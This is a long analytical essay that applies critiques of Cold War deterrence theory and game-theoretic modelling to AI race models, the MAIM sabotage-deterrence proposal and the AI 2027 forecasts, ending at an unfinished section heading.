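*Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (George and Smoke, 1974) presented eleven case studies, from the Berlin blockade of 1948 to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy* (Levy, 2008) explains that Alexander George found existing theories too abstract, too little informed by history and of little use to policy makers. He and Richard Smoke asked the same questions about each case so that they could compare the answers. They wanted to know how deterrence fails, and did not calculate a success rate. One way it fails is that a challenger "designs around" a threat by doing something the threat does not clearly cover. In 1948,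 for instance, the Soviet Union closed the land routes to West Berlin but did not attack the city.

Jervis (1979), in *Deterrence Theory Revisited*, placed their book in a "third wave" of scholarship, after the strategists of the 1950s and 1960s. He called deterrence theory the most important American theory of international relations, but he thought it failed to explain how a state could change an adversary's motives or use rewards. Rapoport had made much the same complaint.

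Jervis also thought that the earlier theorists had paid too much attention to commitments and too little to how much each side cared about the issue itself. Leaders who believe that giving way anywhere will weaken their threats everywhere may fight hard over places that matter little to them. He thought this explained much of American policy in Vietnam.

In *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), Huth and Russett statistically analyzed 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state threatened another and a third state tried to protect the intended victim. They assumed that an attacker weighs the result of attacking, given the chance that the defender will fight, against the result of holding back. Nobody could observe how leaders valued these results, so Huth and Russett used substitutes such as trade and military strength. They admitted that few if any leaders make such firm calculations,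 and that some of their substitutes were poor.

Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties with the threatened state, and when the local military balance favored the defender. Neither alliances nor possession of nuclear weapons made a systematic difference. Huth (1988) later studied 58 cases in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* and found that deterrence was more likely to succeed when the defender could deny the attacker a quick victory.

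Huth and Russett counted 34 successes in the revised set of 58 cases. Green had asked whether anyone could predict governments' behavior better than by tossing a coin. The standard for these cases should be a little higher, because someone who knew nothing and always guessed "success" would be right 59 percent of the time.

Lebow and Stein (1990) re-examined Huth and Russett's cases in *Deterrence: The Elusive Dependent Variable* and reached a very different result. They accepted only ten as real attempts at deterrence of this kind, and at most two of those as successes.

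| Researchers | Cases accepted | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Huth and Russett, revised data | 58 | 34 |
| Lebow and Stein | 10 | 2 |

The two teams defined deterrence in the same way but disagreed about how to tell what leaders intended. Huth and Russett looked for visible signs, such as threats and troop movements. Lebow and Stein wanted evidence that the challenger seriously meant to attack and the defender to resist. They excluded Iraq's threat to Kuwait in 1961, for example, because they thought it was probably a bluff.

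One of the two cases they counted as successes was Egypt's attempt in May 1967 to keep Israel from attacking Syria, but Israel attacked Syria the following month. In the other, the United States stopped Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964. Huth and Russett replied that this case did not belong on the list either, because the United States had threatened Turkey with the loss of economic aid, not with military force.

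Lebow and Stein were right that stopping a bluff is not the same as preventing an attack. But a historian who already knows that no attack took place may too easily conclude that nobody intended one. Documents do not remove this danger, because a government that gives up the idea of attacking early may never draw up a plan for historians to find.

Researchers could disagree even about how to classify famous crises. In 1958 China shelled Quemoy, an island held by the Chinese Nationalists, whom the United States supported. In *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, Achen and Snidal (1989) pointed out that Russett had counted this crisis as a success for deterrence, George and Smoke had counted it as a failure, and Lebow had left it out.

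### The crises that never happened

Deterrence is hard to observe when it succeeds. If it prevents 95 attacks and fails to prevent five, a historian who studies the resulting wars will find five failures and no successes. Achen and Snidal made this objection to the case studies by critics of deterrence theory, whose tests they called "so biased as to be useless". The critics had studied crises, and a crisis usually begins only because a challenger was not deterred at the start.

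Counting every year of peace as a success would be just as misleading, because most countries have no wish to attack each other. Including these countries can also make a real effect look smaller than it is. Achen and Snidal imagined a study in which sharing a superpower ally appeared to lower the chance of war between two countries by 10 percentage points. If half the pairs of countries had never been hostile, the true effect on the other half would be 20 points.

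Political scientists distinguish general deterrence, which prevents any challenge, from immediate deterrence, which tries to stop a challenge already under way. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argued that Huth, Russett, Lebow and Stein had all treated cases of immediate deterrence as a sample of general deterrence. But the same reputation for firmness can make general deterrence more successful and immediate deterrence less so.

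Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 governments are tempted to seize territory from a country's ally. Eighty are opportunists who will back down if they meet resistance, and 20 are determined enough to fight. If the country looks weak, all 100 make threats, but the opportunists give up when it surprises them by mobilizing its army. If the country looks firm from the start, the opportunists never make a threat, and neither do half of the determined governments. The other ten have already accepted the risk of war, so mobilization does not stop them.

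| | Defender looks weak | Defender looks firm |
|---|---|---|
| Governments that make threats | 100 | 10 |
| Back down when the defender mobilizes | 80 | 0 |
| Attack | 20 | 10 |
| Success rate in crises | 80% | 0% |

The firm defender suffers half as many attacks, but a researcher who studies only the crises would conclude that its threats are useless.

Fearon found this pattern in two German decisions. When Germany used warships to collect debts from Venezuela in 1903, its diplomats did not expect the United States to interfere. President Theodore Roosevelt assembled a large fleet in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, though Roosevelt probably would not have gone to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor thought there was about an even chance that Russia would fight for Serbia, and he supported Austria anyway. Russia's mobilization convinced the Germans that Russia would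 fight, but they did not stop.

This can explain why Lebow and Stein found so few successes. By removing cases whose threats were not very credible, they also removed many opportunists who would have backed down. Bad luck is unlikely to explain their result, because if each of their ten cases had a 59 percent chance of success, the probability of two or fewer successes would be only about 1.6 percent. Some of the gap may still come from differences in how the teams judged outcomes.

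By the same reasoning, Huth and Russett's finding about nuclear weapons does not show that they fail to deter, although it may seem to. If nuclear weapons frighten off opportunists before any crisis begins, they could prevent many attacks and still show no effect among the crises that do occur. The finding also gives no evidence that nuclear weapons succeed in deterring attacks.

Fearon also questioned classifying each case as either a success or a failure. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, and he did not attack that year. Huth and Russett counted this as a failure because the defenders had made large concessions under threat. But a threat that reduces a challenger's demands has partly succeeded. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* dealt with this by adding compromise as a third outcome, in a new set of cases from 1895 to 1985.

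Other results were more favorable to deterrence theory. Huth, Gelpi and Bennett examined 97 confrontations between great powers from 1816 to 1984 and found considerable support for hypotheses drawn from the theory. *Practicing Coercion* reanalyzed Lebow and Stein's data by asking which conditions were necessary or sufficient for success, and found that those data supported the theory better than its defenders' data did. It also concluded that historical records alone were unlikely to settle the debate.

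Much of this evidence comes from before 1945. It shows that threats of war sometimes influence governments, which few of the critics denied. It cannot show how many surviving bombers would have deterred the Soviet Union, or whether two governments could fight a limited nuclear war without destroying each other's cities. Measurement also remains a problem. HCSS's *Dancing in the Dark* (2023) compares officials who practice deterrence to dancers in the dark, who know their own moves but can only guess at their partners' intentions.

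### Threats a rational government would carry out

As late as 1989, Achen and Snidal acknowledged in a note that game theorists had no fully satisfactory theory of rational deterrence. The main difficulty was still explaining why anyone should believe a threat that would be ruinous to carry out.

Suppose a challenger can seize some territory. If it does and the defender gives way, the challenger gains 1 and the defender loses 1. If the defender fights, both lose 99. The defender threatens to fight, and the challenger believes the threat and does not attack. This is an equilibrium in the usual sense, because the challenger would lose by attacking and the defender would gain nothing by changing a plan it never has to carry out. But if the challenger did attack, the defender would lose 1 by giving way and 99 by fighting, so a rational defender would give way.

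In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, which an equilibrium passes only if the players would still want to carry out their plans at every point in the game, including points they never expect to reach. The empty promise fails this test. Perfect deterrence theory takes its name from Selten's test (Zagare 2023). According to *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, the older theory had to treat governments as rational when an enemy deters them but irrational when they threaten mutual destruction.

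Under Selten's test, a strategist must show that the defender in the example would find losing the territory worse than fighting. Otherwise the threat to fight is not credible. Making war more terrible does not strengthen the threat, because it gives the defender another reason to surrender the territory. A threat to defend one's own capital may pass this test when a threat to defend a distant ally does not, which fits Jervis's emphasis on how much each side cares about the issue.

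In later models, each government may also be unsure what the other wants. Fearon argued that a threat is informative only if making it would hurt a bluffer more than a government that means it. A president who publicly promises to defend an ally may lose support at home by backing down, so a president who expects to back down has a reason not to make the promise. This does not work equally well for every leader. In 1990, for example, it was hard to tell whether Saddam Hussein, the ruler of Iraq, would suffer at home if he backed down. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) add that the early stages of a crisis seem the most dangerous, because neither side clearly understands what the other will not tolerate.

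These models answer one of the critics' objections well, because a theorist no longer has to assume that a threat will be believed or that both governments know each other's aims. The models can also produce non-obvious predictions. For example, in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), Fearon used such a model to refine the common belief that threats work better when the defender cares more about the issue, and tested the result on the 58 cases. Ordinary statistical methods don't account for how each side responds to the other, so Signorino and Tarar built that interaction into the test in *Unified Theory and Test of Deterrence* (2006).

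Rapoport's objections hold up better. Selten's test removes some equilibria, but games in which players are unsure of each other's aims often have several equilibria that pass it. The models still need payoffs for events such as the loss of a capital, and a theorist who treats these payoffs as unknown must assume a probability for each possible value. Most models also fix each government's aims at the start, so they cannot explain how those aims might change.

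Achen and Snidal gave an odd answer to Green's demand for evidence of rationality. They disagreed with each other about whether leaders usually make anything like the calculations in the theory, but said that either view was compatible with it as long as leaders behaved as if they made such calculations. That defense is reasonable where researchers can observe enough behavior to check it, but they had none to observe for the decision to start or continue a nuclear war between two nuclear powers.

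## Do the objections to game theory apply to AI races and AI deterrence?

Since 2013, researchers have used similar games to study the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the economic and military work people do, and superintelligence, which would do that work far better than people. They have as little direct evidence as the nuclear strategists had, because no country has yet used a superintelligence to dominate a rival or lost control of one. Some have written formal models of the race, while others have argued, mostly without mathematics, that states could deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

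### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, so *e* measures how hostile the teams are.

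If none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, even its own, each will choose

*s* = μ/(*en*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and two teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), *s* is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams it is 80 percent. If each of two teams learns its own capability, the chance rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to keep up.

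*To regulate or not* (2019) modeled a race over many rounds in which developers who ignore safety move faster and save money, but bear the risk alone. In the newer models of states and firms, a catastrophe would harm everyone.

RAND, where Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, returned to it in 2025. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, described two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. At equal speeds each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

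(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains on average by accelerating alone. If A is 100, B is 60 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 8, so both countries accelerate if *c* is 5. If *c* is 10, the game is a stag hunt, and mutual caution is also an equilibrium. In a version with many rounds, caution is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime.

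*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two unequal states that choose between racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing, which carries none. Both pause if they consider a catastrophe terrible enough, and both race if they fear a rival's victory more. Between these extremes, either outcome may be stable, or the leader may pause while the weaker state races in the hope of overtaking it.

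The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh studied two firms instead of two states. Their paper *Racing to Ruin* (2026) assumes that a firm that stops developing AI cannot start again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets firms change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. In this model, the danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of the safety research. The firms can race, or they can pace, which means the leader waits for safety research to catch up. Of the two, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, both are at intermediate risk, and only pacing is when the risk is high.

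### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that if a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. The sabotage could start with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and wider hostilities. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

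In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney objected that nuclear deterrence has advantages that MAIM lacks. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim knows who launched it, and retaliation is almost certain to succeed. AI improves gradually, so a state may never find a clear moment to act. It also could not be sure that sabotage would work or that the victim would not escalate. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

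The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors stopping the development of superintelligence, doubted that sabotage would do more than delay a rival. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit. In tabletop exercises, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept making progress.

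In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that critics were judging MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, so it can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. This is a good reply. MAIM also avoids the problem of Field's submarine commander, because a government that sabotages a rival's project may save itself and so has a selfish reason to carry out the threat.

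They proposed that states intervene when AI research becomes fully automated, and cited projections that such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argued that a threat need not be precise, since the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has shut down its power grid. This example is weaker, because perhaps nobody wanted to shut down the grid anyway.

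By 2026 some RAND researchers preferred to make sabotage less tempting. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposed making American AI more resilient, drawing on the changes that had stabilized the nuclear rivalry. But threats of sabotage remained part of some plans for cooperation between the United States and China. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of several rival companies supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back international work on the tools a slowdown would need.

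### When the risk estimate decides the game

Rapoport's objection that nobody can measure the payoffs is even more damaging for AI races than it was for nuclear strategy. An invented example shows why. If two countries are both careful, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. But any racing, by one country or both, brings a catastrophe with probability *p*, and a catastrophe is worth −10 to each. Against a careful rival, racing therefore brings on average

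4(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 4 − 14*p*.

This is better than the 3 from mutual caution only if *p* is below 1/14, or about 7 percent. Against a racing rival, racing yields 1 − 11*p* and caution yields −10*p*, so racing is better unless catastrophe is certain.

| What a country gets on average | *p* = 5% | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Both are careful | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 0.45 | −0.1 |
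| It is careful and the other races | −0.5 | −1 |

If the risk is 5 percent, this game is a prisoner's dilemma, but if it is 10 percent, the game is a stag hunt, in which mutual caution is also an equilibrium. Two advisers who disagree only about which figure is right will therefore disagree about whether a promise to be careful could hold without enforcement.

The value assigned to a catastrophe, −10, matters as much as its probability. If that value is −100, racing is the best response to a cautious rival only when the risk of catastrophe is below about 1 percent, but if it is −3, the limit rises to about 14 percent.

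Published estimates of the danger don't settle which game an AI race is. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, September 2026) lists estimates from prominent people in AI that range from 10 to 25 percent. These estimates cover the overall danger, but the choice between racing and caution depends on how much danger racing adds. Suppose racing brings a 10 percent risk and mutual caution still brings an 8 percent risk. Mutual caution is then worth 1.96 and racing alone is worth 2.6, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

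*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which disputes the view that states should race, uses its payoff tables only to rank outcomes. The measurement objection still applies, because when racing carries a chance of catastrophe, the ranking itself depends on the size and probability of the loss. The objection therefore holds fully against anyone who claims to know which game the United States and China are playing. It does not affect conditional results such as the inequality that Abraham and colleagues derived, which is correct whatever the true values of A, B, *c* and *x* are.

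The objection also applies fully to confident claims that MAIM would deter. Suppose a state values dominating the world at 1 and losing its AI project to sabotage at -0.1. Racing is then worthwhile unless sabotage has more than a 91 percent chance of stopping the project. If the attackers also do enough damage elsewhere to lower the second value to -1, racing stops being worthwhile at 50 percent. This is why MIRI expected threats against AI projects alone to be too weak, and thought states would have to threaten wider attacks, which would increase the danger of war. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, and might avoid the riskiest methods.

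The state making the threat faces a similar calculation. If it considers nuclear war ten times as bad as domination by a rival, sabotage is worthwhile only if it is more than ten times as likely to stop the project as to start such a war. Sabotage with a 50 percent chance of success would then justify a risk of war of up to 5 percent. If the state considers war only twice as bad, the same sabotage would justify a risk of up to 25 percent. Washington has no reliable way to learn which assumption is closer to Beijing's view.

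### More than one stable outcome

Rapoport's second objection was that many games have no single solution. It holds partly against the race models. In the example with a 10 percent risk, mutual caution and mutual racing are both equilibria. Let *t* be the probability, in one country's eyes, that the other will be careful. Caution is the better choice when

*t* > (1 − *p*)/(13*p*).

The country therefore needs to be at least 69 percent confident in its rival if the risk is 10 percent, but only 31 percent confident if the risk is 20 percent. The payoffs do not show how confident it will be.

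The objection fails when the risk is low enough, because racing is then the only equilibrium. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, a high enough risk also rules out constant racing, partly because a firm that pauses can count on its rival's wish to avoid disaster. In the invented race, by contrast, a country that is careful alone does nothing to reduce the danger. As Rapoport wanted theorists to do, Fudenberg and Koh also report both equilibria at intermediate risk without assuming that the better one will prevail.

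Small changes to the assumptions can produce a different game. Abraham and colleagues assumed that a second racing country adds no further danger, and found the conditions for Chicken unrealistic within their model, but they acknowledged that changing this assumption would change the game. Suppose, in the invented race, that one racing country brings a 5 percent risk and two bring a 20 percent risk. A country still does better by racing if its rival is careful (3.3 versus 3), but it now does better by being careful if its rival races (−0.5 versus −1.2), which makes the game Chicken. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, calls the current race a game of chicken, while *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. Choosing safely between these labels requires an estimate of how much danger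 a second racer adds.

The models also give different answers about whether openness helps. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know more about their capabilities generally take more risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's July model, a firm that can see its rival stop has a reason to stop too. If it can see the rival stop immediately and knows the rival is rational, the race ends at or before a definite limit. The results differ partly because of what the players learn and whether they can respond. Armstrong's teams choose a safety level only once, so no team can reward another for being careful. Even in the July model, faster detection can at first do harm when trust is moderate, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop. Advice to "be transparent" therefore needs to specify what should be visible, and how quickly.

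The objection applies fully to MAIM. The threat of sabotage might lead both states to hold back, or they might keep sabotaging each other while AI advances more slowly, as in the tabletop exercises. The United States could also protect its data centers and commit itself to massive retaliation, which Wildeford and Delaney considered risky but not obviously worse. If China had already committed itself to sabotage, neither state could back down, like drivers in a game of chicken who have both thrown away their steering wheels.

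*The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* makes the stronger claim that MAIM does not settle into an equilibrium. Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and choices has at least one equilibrium if players can randomize their choices, so the claim cannot be true of any such game. The problem with MAIM is that nobody has shown which equilibrium countries would reach.

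### Governments, companies and disagreement

Green's objection to treating a government as one rational actor partly applies to both AI races and AI deterrence. Abraham and colleagues assume that each country directs its companies, but companies may want something different from their governments. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, if he would support a pause provided that all his competitors stopped as well. He replied, "I think so." This sounds more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, but it is weak evidence, since he gave up nothing by saying it. Even if every company sincerely held this view, a model with one player per country could not represent companies that want to pause under a government that wants to race.

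Rational governments can also reach a bad result by disagreeing about the danger. Suppose that, in the invented race, one government estimates the risk at 5 percent and the other at 10. The first will race whatever the other does. The second would like both to be careful, but it will race too if it understands the first government's view. Agencies within a government can also disagree about the risk, and the one that wins the argument may decide the policy. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among the things their model leaves out.

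Fudenberg and Koh's July paper holds up better against Green's criticism than most Cold War models did, because it does not assume that players trust each other to be rational. In the model, each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, and neither sees immediately when the other has stopped. If trust is too low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational.

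MAIM requires less rationality than this in one respect. As MIRI pointed out, deterrence requires only that a government respond to costs and benefits, not that it be perfectly rational. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, supporters of MAIM predicted that Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin would not "stand idly by" if an American monopoly on power were imminent. Their prediction is plausible if the two leaders know that the monopoly is imminent.

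A bid for AI dominance is much harder to detect than a missile attack, because even the developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. Suppose 2 percent of large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and a rival's intelligence service correctly identifies 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. For every 1,000 projects, it will raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. A government that sabotaged a project after every alarm would be wrong more than four times out of five, even if it were perfectly rational.

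Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, had worried about premature attacks of this kind. Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that poor intelligence makes conflict more likely, but argued that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They wanted states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would reduce false alarms. MIRI found this circular, since a state must be able to detect a dangerous project before it can use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Ordinary spying could provide enough information to begin with, so the proposal is not entirely circular, but states would have to make their first threats when their information was worst.

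Domestic politics also makes the response to a threat harder to predict. Wildeford and Delaney noted that an American president who negotiated after a Chinese threat might look weak, and so might refuse a settlement that was good for the country.

### What the choice of game leaves out

Abraham and colleagues describe their model as "mathematically neutral". That is true of the algebra, but choosing the players, options and costs involves value judgments, so Rapoport's objection about hidden values partly holds.

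Their model has two countries, and people everywhere else count only if one of those countries cares about them. Whether they count can change the answer. In the invented race, suppose each racing country loses 10 in a catastrophe and the rest of the world loses another 80. A government that counts only its own country's loss will race against a careful rival if the risk is below 7 percent. A government that also counts everyone else's losses, including its rival's, faces a loss of 100 and should be careful unless the risk is below about 1 percent. (For simplicity, this leaves out its rival's other payoffs.) Fudenberg and Koh make a similar choice in their September model, where firms lose only their profits in a disaster, and they acknowledge that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society.

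The results also depend on which options a model includes. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of the two countries will build AGI, which rules out the possibility that neither does. Roussel and colleagues include a pause but assume it carries no risk of catastrophe, which makes pausing look better than it might be in practice. Two members of the Roussel team belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it can be done safely and with strong public support. As with the professors who consulted for the Pentagon, this affiliation is a reason to check the assumptions, which the team has stated clearly enough for anyone to change.

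Morton Davis's defense of game theory still works against the stronger charge that the mathematics itself favors hostility. Armstrong and colleagues treat hostility as a variable, *e*. In their model with two uninformed teams and μ = 1, reducing *e* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 50 percent to zero. A reader who thinks the teams would mind losing less can use a lower value of *e* and recalculate the risk.

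Readers can question a model's inputs only if they know enough about the real race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Citizens faced the same problem in the 1950s with Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases.

The debate over MAIM includes an open disagreement about values. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the bid for dominance is coercive and that sabotage is self-defense. The two sides could agree on every payoff and still disagree about this, because it depends on whether a country has a right to build superintelligence without its rivals' consent. Wildeford and Delaney also pointed out that accepting MAIM could preserve the present balance of power and give up a chance to use AI to make the world more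 liberal and democratic. A strategist who judges policies only by whether they prevent war assumes that this chance is not worth the risk.

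## Do the objections to invented numbers apply to AI forecasts and risk estimates?

The AI race models need outside estimates of how soon the decisive systems will arrive and how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. People who make these estimates face the same complaints that Green made about Kahn's casualty figures. Forecasters of AI progress can answer more of those complaints than people who estimate the risk of catastrophe can, because researchers can compare the forecasts with new measurements every few months.

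### The model behind *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over its own development during 2027 and becomes superintelligent. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. Eli Lifland, a co-author, later explained the choice of format on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a detailed story is useful even if that story is unlikely.

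A statistical model supported the dates. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding work of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast and much more cheaply. Their simpler method used measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI can complete at a given success rate. In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent success.

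The forecasters estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Reaching a target *n* doublings away would then take 4.5*n* months. They gave about the same probability to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. On that curve the time needed is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

They also had to decide what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work. Lifland chose 10 years, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. If a working year is 2,000 hours, these targets are about 10 and 16 doublings away. The table leaves out the model's other adjustments, such as AI's help with AI research.

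| Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |

With Lifland's target, choosing the faster curve brings the date forward by three years.

### A physicist checks the code

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which mainly criticized the faster curve. Its formula can never give more than 45 months, however distant the goal, because the time horizon becomes infinite at that point. An AI whose horizon today was a nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon just as soon. When a reader started the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

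Lifland and Jurkovic could defend the curve as an approximation over a short period, but other curves were also compatible with the data. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted them, some only if one ignored the older points. The arrival times these curves implied for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

The forecasters preferred a more complicated method, which started from the date when AI would match the best human scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They fitted a curve to past scores, but had to guess the highest score AI could reach. They guessed 2.0, and the best humans score about 1.5. If they had guessed 1.4, the curve would never have reached the human level. The simulation used a range of dates chosen by each forecaster instead of the fitted curve, which had at most informed their choices.

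The method then added the months needed to close a series of gaps between RE-Bench and real work, such as coping with huge codebases or vague instructions. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that people tend to discover more gaps once AI has closed the ones they listed. The forecasters had allowed for this with an entry for "other" gaps, which Lifland put at 5.5 months, Jurkovic at 3, and outside forecasters from the company FutureSearch at almost 15. An explicit guess was an improvement on Kahn's team, which had left out the effects it had not studied, but nobody had any data to base the guess on.

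Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed that a graph they had publicized did not represent the model, but they still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They called their forecast the best available and challenged others to do better. As titotal pointed out, the best available forecast can still be too inaccurate to plan around. In December 2025 they added a notice that the forecast relied "substantially on intuitive judgment", which they considered unavoidable because there was too little evidence to extrapolate from. They also disclosed a coding error that had shifted the model's median by about nine months.

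Green's complaint about chosen inputs therefore applies almost fully to this model, but his complaint that nobody could replicate Kahn's work does not. Lifland and Jurkovic published their code and listed nearly every guess beside the name of the person who made it, so a stranger working in spare time could rerun the model and show where the answer came from.

### Checking forecasts against events

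Kahn never learned whether his table of recovery times was right, but in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own forecasts after ten months. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85 percent on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5 percent. It had predicted annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. They estimated that overall progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to 75 percent.

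That summary still depended on how the results were averaged. Averaging by category gave between 58 and 66 percent, while the mean across individual predictions was 75 percent and the median was 84 percent. The forecasters also graded themselves. But they published each prediction and its result, so readers could average the results differently.

The forecasts then changed quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited new models that had done better than they expected.

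The newsletter Understanding AI noted that the new model Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest problems in METR's test suite. As a result, METR could no longer tell how much better the model was than its predecessors, so the apparent acceleration might have been a statistical accident.

In the fall, METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4.

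Few forecasters had expected this. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose opinion Kokotajlo had partly relied on, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, putting this measure five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Less than three months earlier, such a speed-up had a probability below 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. All of them now expected an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's entire human research staff.

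The surprise supports both sides of the 2025 argument. Kokotajlo's team was right to take very fast progress seriously, and titotal was right that the models understated the uncertainty, although one surprise at odds of 1 in 25 could also be bad luck. A forecast that shifts this much in three months is a poor basis for any plan that depends on a particular year. But the forecasters changed their minds in response to a measurement, and no one could measure how a bombed economy would recover. Blackett's objection about missing data therefore applies only weakly to short-range forecasts of AI progress.

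The objection holds more strongly as forecasts move away from what METR can measure. Most of METR's evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, but research also requires deciding what to work on. METR did not measure the danger either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been "low", but did not put a number on it.

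### Multiplying six steps

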